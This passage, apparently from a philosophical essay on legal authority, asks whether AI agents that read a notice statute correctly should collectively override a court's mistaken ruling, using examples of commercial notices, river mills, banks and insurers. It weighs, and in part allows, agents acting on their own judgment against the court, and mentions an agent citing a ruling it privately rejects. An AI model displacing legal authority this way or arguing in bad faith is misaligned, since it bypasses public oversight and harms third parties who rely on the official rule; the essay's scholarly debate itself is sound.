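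Other experiments also suggest that people and AI agents can have trouble coordinating with each other. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs in a task where partners described images to each other over several rounds. According to its subtitle, people and models form conventions, "just not with each other." Even a shared announcement may not help them coordinate. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents and people who received the same traffic warning responded in opposite ways.

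A published court ruling becomes more valuable if AI agents and people find different things obvious. They can't then coordinate by relying on their own sense of what stands out, but both can look up the ruling. An agent that wants a human clerk to see its notice should therefore give the ruling more weight than it would if the notice were for another copy of itself.

None of these experiments tested readings of a legal text. The letters and cities had no correct answer, whereas we assume that the agents read the statute correctly and the court doesn't. No court had ruled on which letter to use, and a mismatch harmed nobody outside the game. Ashery and colleagues and Flint and colleagues also used groups of a single model, with no people. When *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of agents in human groups, the groups did not change steadily as the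 share rose, so a formula based only on that share may predict real firms badly. The experiments make it plausible that copies could switch together and that a minority could sometimes lead the rest to switch, but they don't show how many agents it would take to displace a ruling on notice.

### Whether the reason moves with the practice

Suppose agents come to handle 90 percent of commercial notices and all of them use e-mail. Suppliers assign their clerks to check e-mail instead of paper mail, though the ruling that requires paper still stands. For Raz and Regan, the reason to use paper disappears when the practice does, just as the reason to follow a law disappears when people forget it. It doesn't matter that software started the new practice or that no official approved it, since merchants have often developed customs without asking a court.

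This seems right about what a sender should do after the switch, but it doesn't show that the agents should have started it. Raz and Regan could object to the switch at 40 or 70 percent because it harms firms that still use paper. A single dissenter can say that one e-mail makes little difference, like one more barbecue on Raz's bare hillside, but that excuse doesn't apply to a model that makes the same choice for thousands of firms.

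Finnis would have a deeper objection to most firms following a model's reading over the court's. The public already has an accepted procedure for deciding what statutes mean. If the company that trained the model bypasses that procedure, it looks more like the usurper he tells people not to follow, even though its following might seem to pass his test for presumptive authority. Firms without agents had no chance to argue their side, and another company with enough customers could later displace a ruling that the first company's clients depend on.

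Alexander and Schauer could add that a model is a poor source of settlement. Its developer may release a new version that reads the statute differently, and a rival's model may read it in a third way. Unlike a court, the developer has no duty to follow its earlier readings or to explain why it changed them, so agreement among copies could end suddenly.

Their theory rests the Supreme Court's authority on acceptance, however, so it has trouble with a lasting switch. If officials and firms came to accept a model's readings as final, the model would have the acceptance that the two authors' mock constitution lacked. Using e-mail because everyone else does is much weaker than this kind of acceptance, since a firm can follow a practice without thinking that anyone had the right to create it.

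The force of the objection about bypassing the public depends on what the switch does to other people. With notices, firms that follow the court lose for a while, but they can recover by checking their e-mail. Suppose instead that copies of one model run nine of the ten mills on a river, and all nine stop cooling their water because the statute bans only chemicals. The tenth mill needs cool water for its machines and can't solve its problem by joining the others. The nine mills save money at its expense, so their agreement about the statute doesn't make the switch a solution to a coordination problem.

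Even for notices, it is hard to justify agents switching privately while a public switch is available. If the court corrected its mistake from an announced date, every firm would gain the 8 without the mismatches in the table. The agents have a better case for switching on their own if the court refuses to reconsider for years. They could then send notices by both paper and e-mail until nearly every supplier had begun to check its inbox, which would cost their clients some postage but spare other firms most of the losses.

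### Dealings between AI agents only

The flour supplier might also use an agent, and both agents might correctly read the statute as allowing e-mail. If the supplier's agent checks the inbox, the firms can reach each other without paper. The court's misreading then no longer helps them coordinate, however many other firms still follow it.

The two firms can still have different interests even when their agents share a reading. If the supplier wants to sell another month's flour, its agent may agree in private that the e-mail was valid and still cite the ruling to keep the bakeries paying. The bakeries can avoid this by getting the supplier to agree in writing, before any dispute, to accept e-mailed notices. When both sides want to end the contract, they can sign an agreement to end it, and then it hardly matters which reading of the notice rule is correct.

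Other people may still have plans that depend on the contract. Suppose a bank lends to the supplier based on the supplier's list of current customers. The bank's analyst knows the court's ruling, finds no paper notice from the bakeries and assumes their contract is still in force. The supplier then fails, and the people collecting its debts demand payment for flour that the bakeries thought they had cancelled. The two agents understood each other, but their use of e-mail misled the analyst, who wasn't part of the conversation.

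A printed notice costs the bakeries 40. If such a dispute would cost them 5,000, printing is worthwhile when the chance of one is above 0.8 percent. Avoiding a lost lawsuit is part of the reason to print, but the bank's plans also matter in their own right. Even if the bakeries were sure to escape payment, the bank might have made a loan it would otherwise have refused. The agents could prevent this without a printed notice by telling the bank that the contract has ended.

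Insurers have similar concerns. The Lawfare proceedings point out that liability for harm done by AI agents encourages safer behavior only if insurers can price the risks accurately or help reduce them. An insurer that covers thousands of firms using the same model would need to know which contracts a court would treat as in force. If the court rejected the model's reading, all those firms might claim at once. The insurer may therefore require its customers to follow the court's reading, or charge them more if they don't.

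Banks and insurers could also use agents that share the better reading. The bank's agent would then find the e-mail and remove the contract from its list. As more outsiders use such agents, fewer people rely on the official reading in their plans, though future buyers of land still do.

Finally, the two agents may need a court for a different dispute. They might agree that e-mail is valid but disagree about whether one arrived before the June 30 deadline. A judge who applies the paper rule would reject the e-mail without deciding when it arrived. The agents could appoint a private arbitrator who accepts their reading of the statute, but the arbitrator's decision may not bind the bank. So even two agents that are right about the law have some reason to keep a paper copy, unless they can resolve every likely dispute between themselves and nobody else has a stake in the result.
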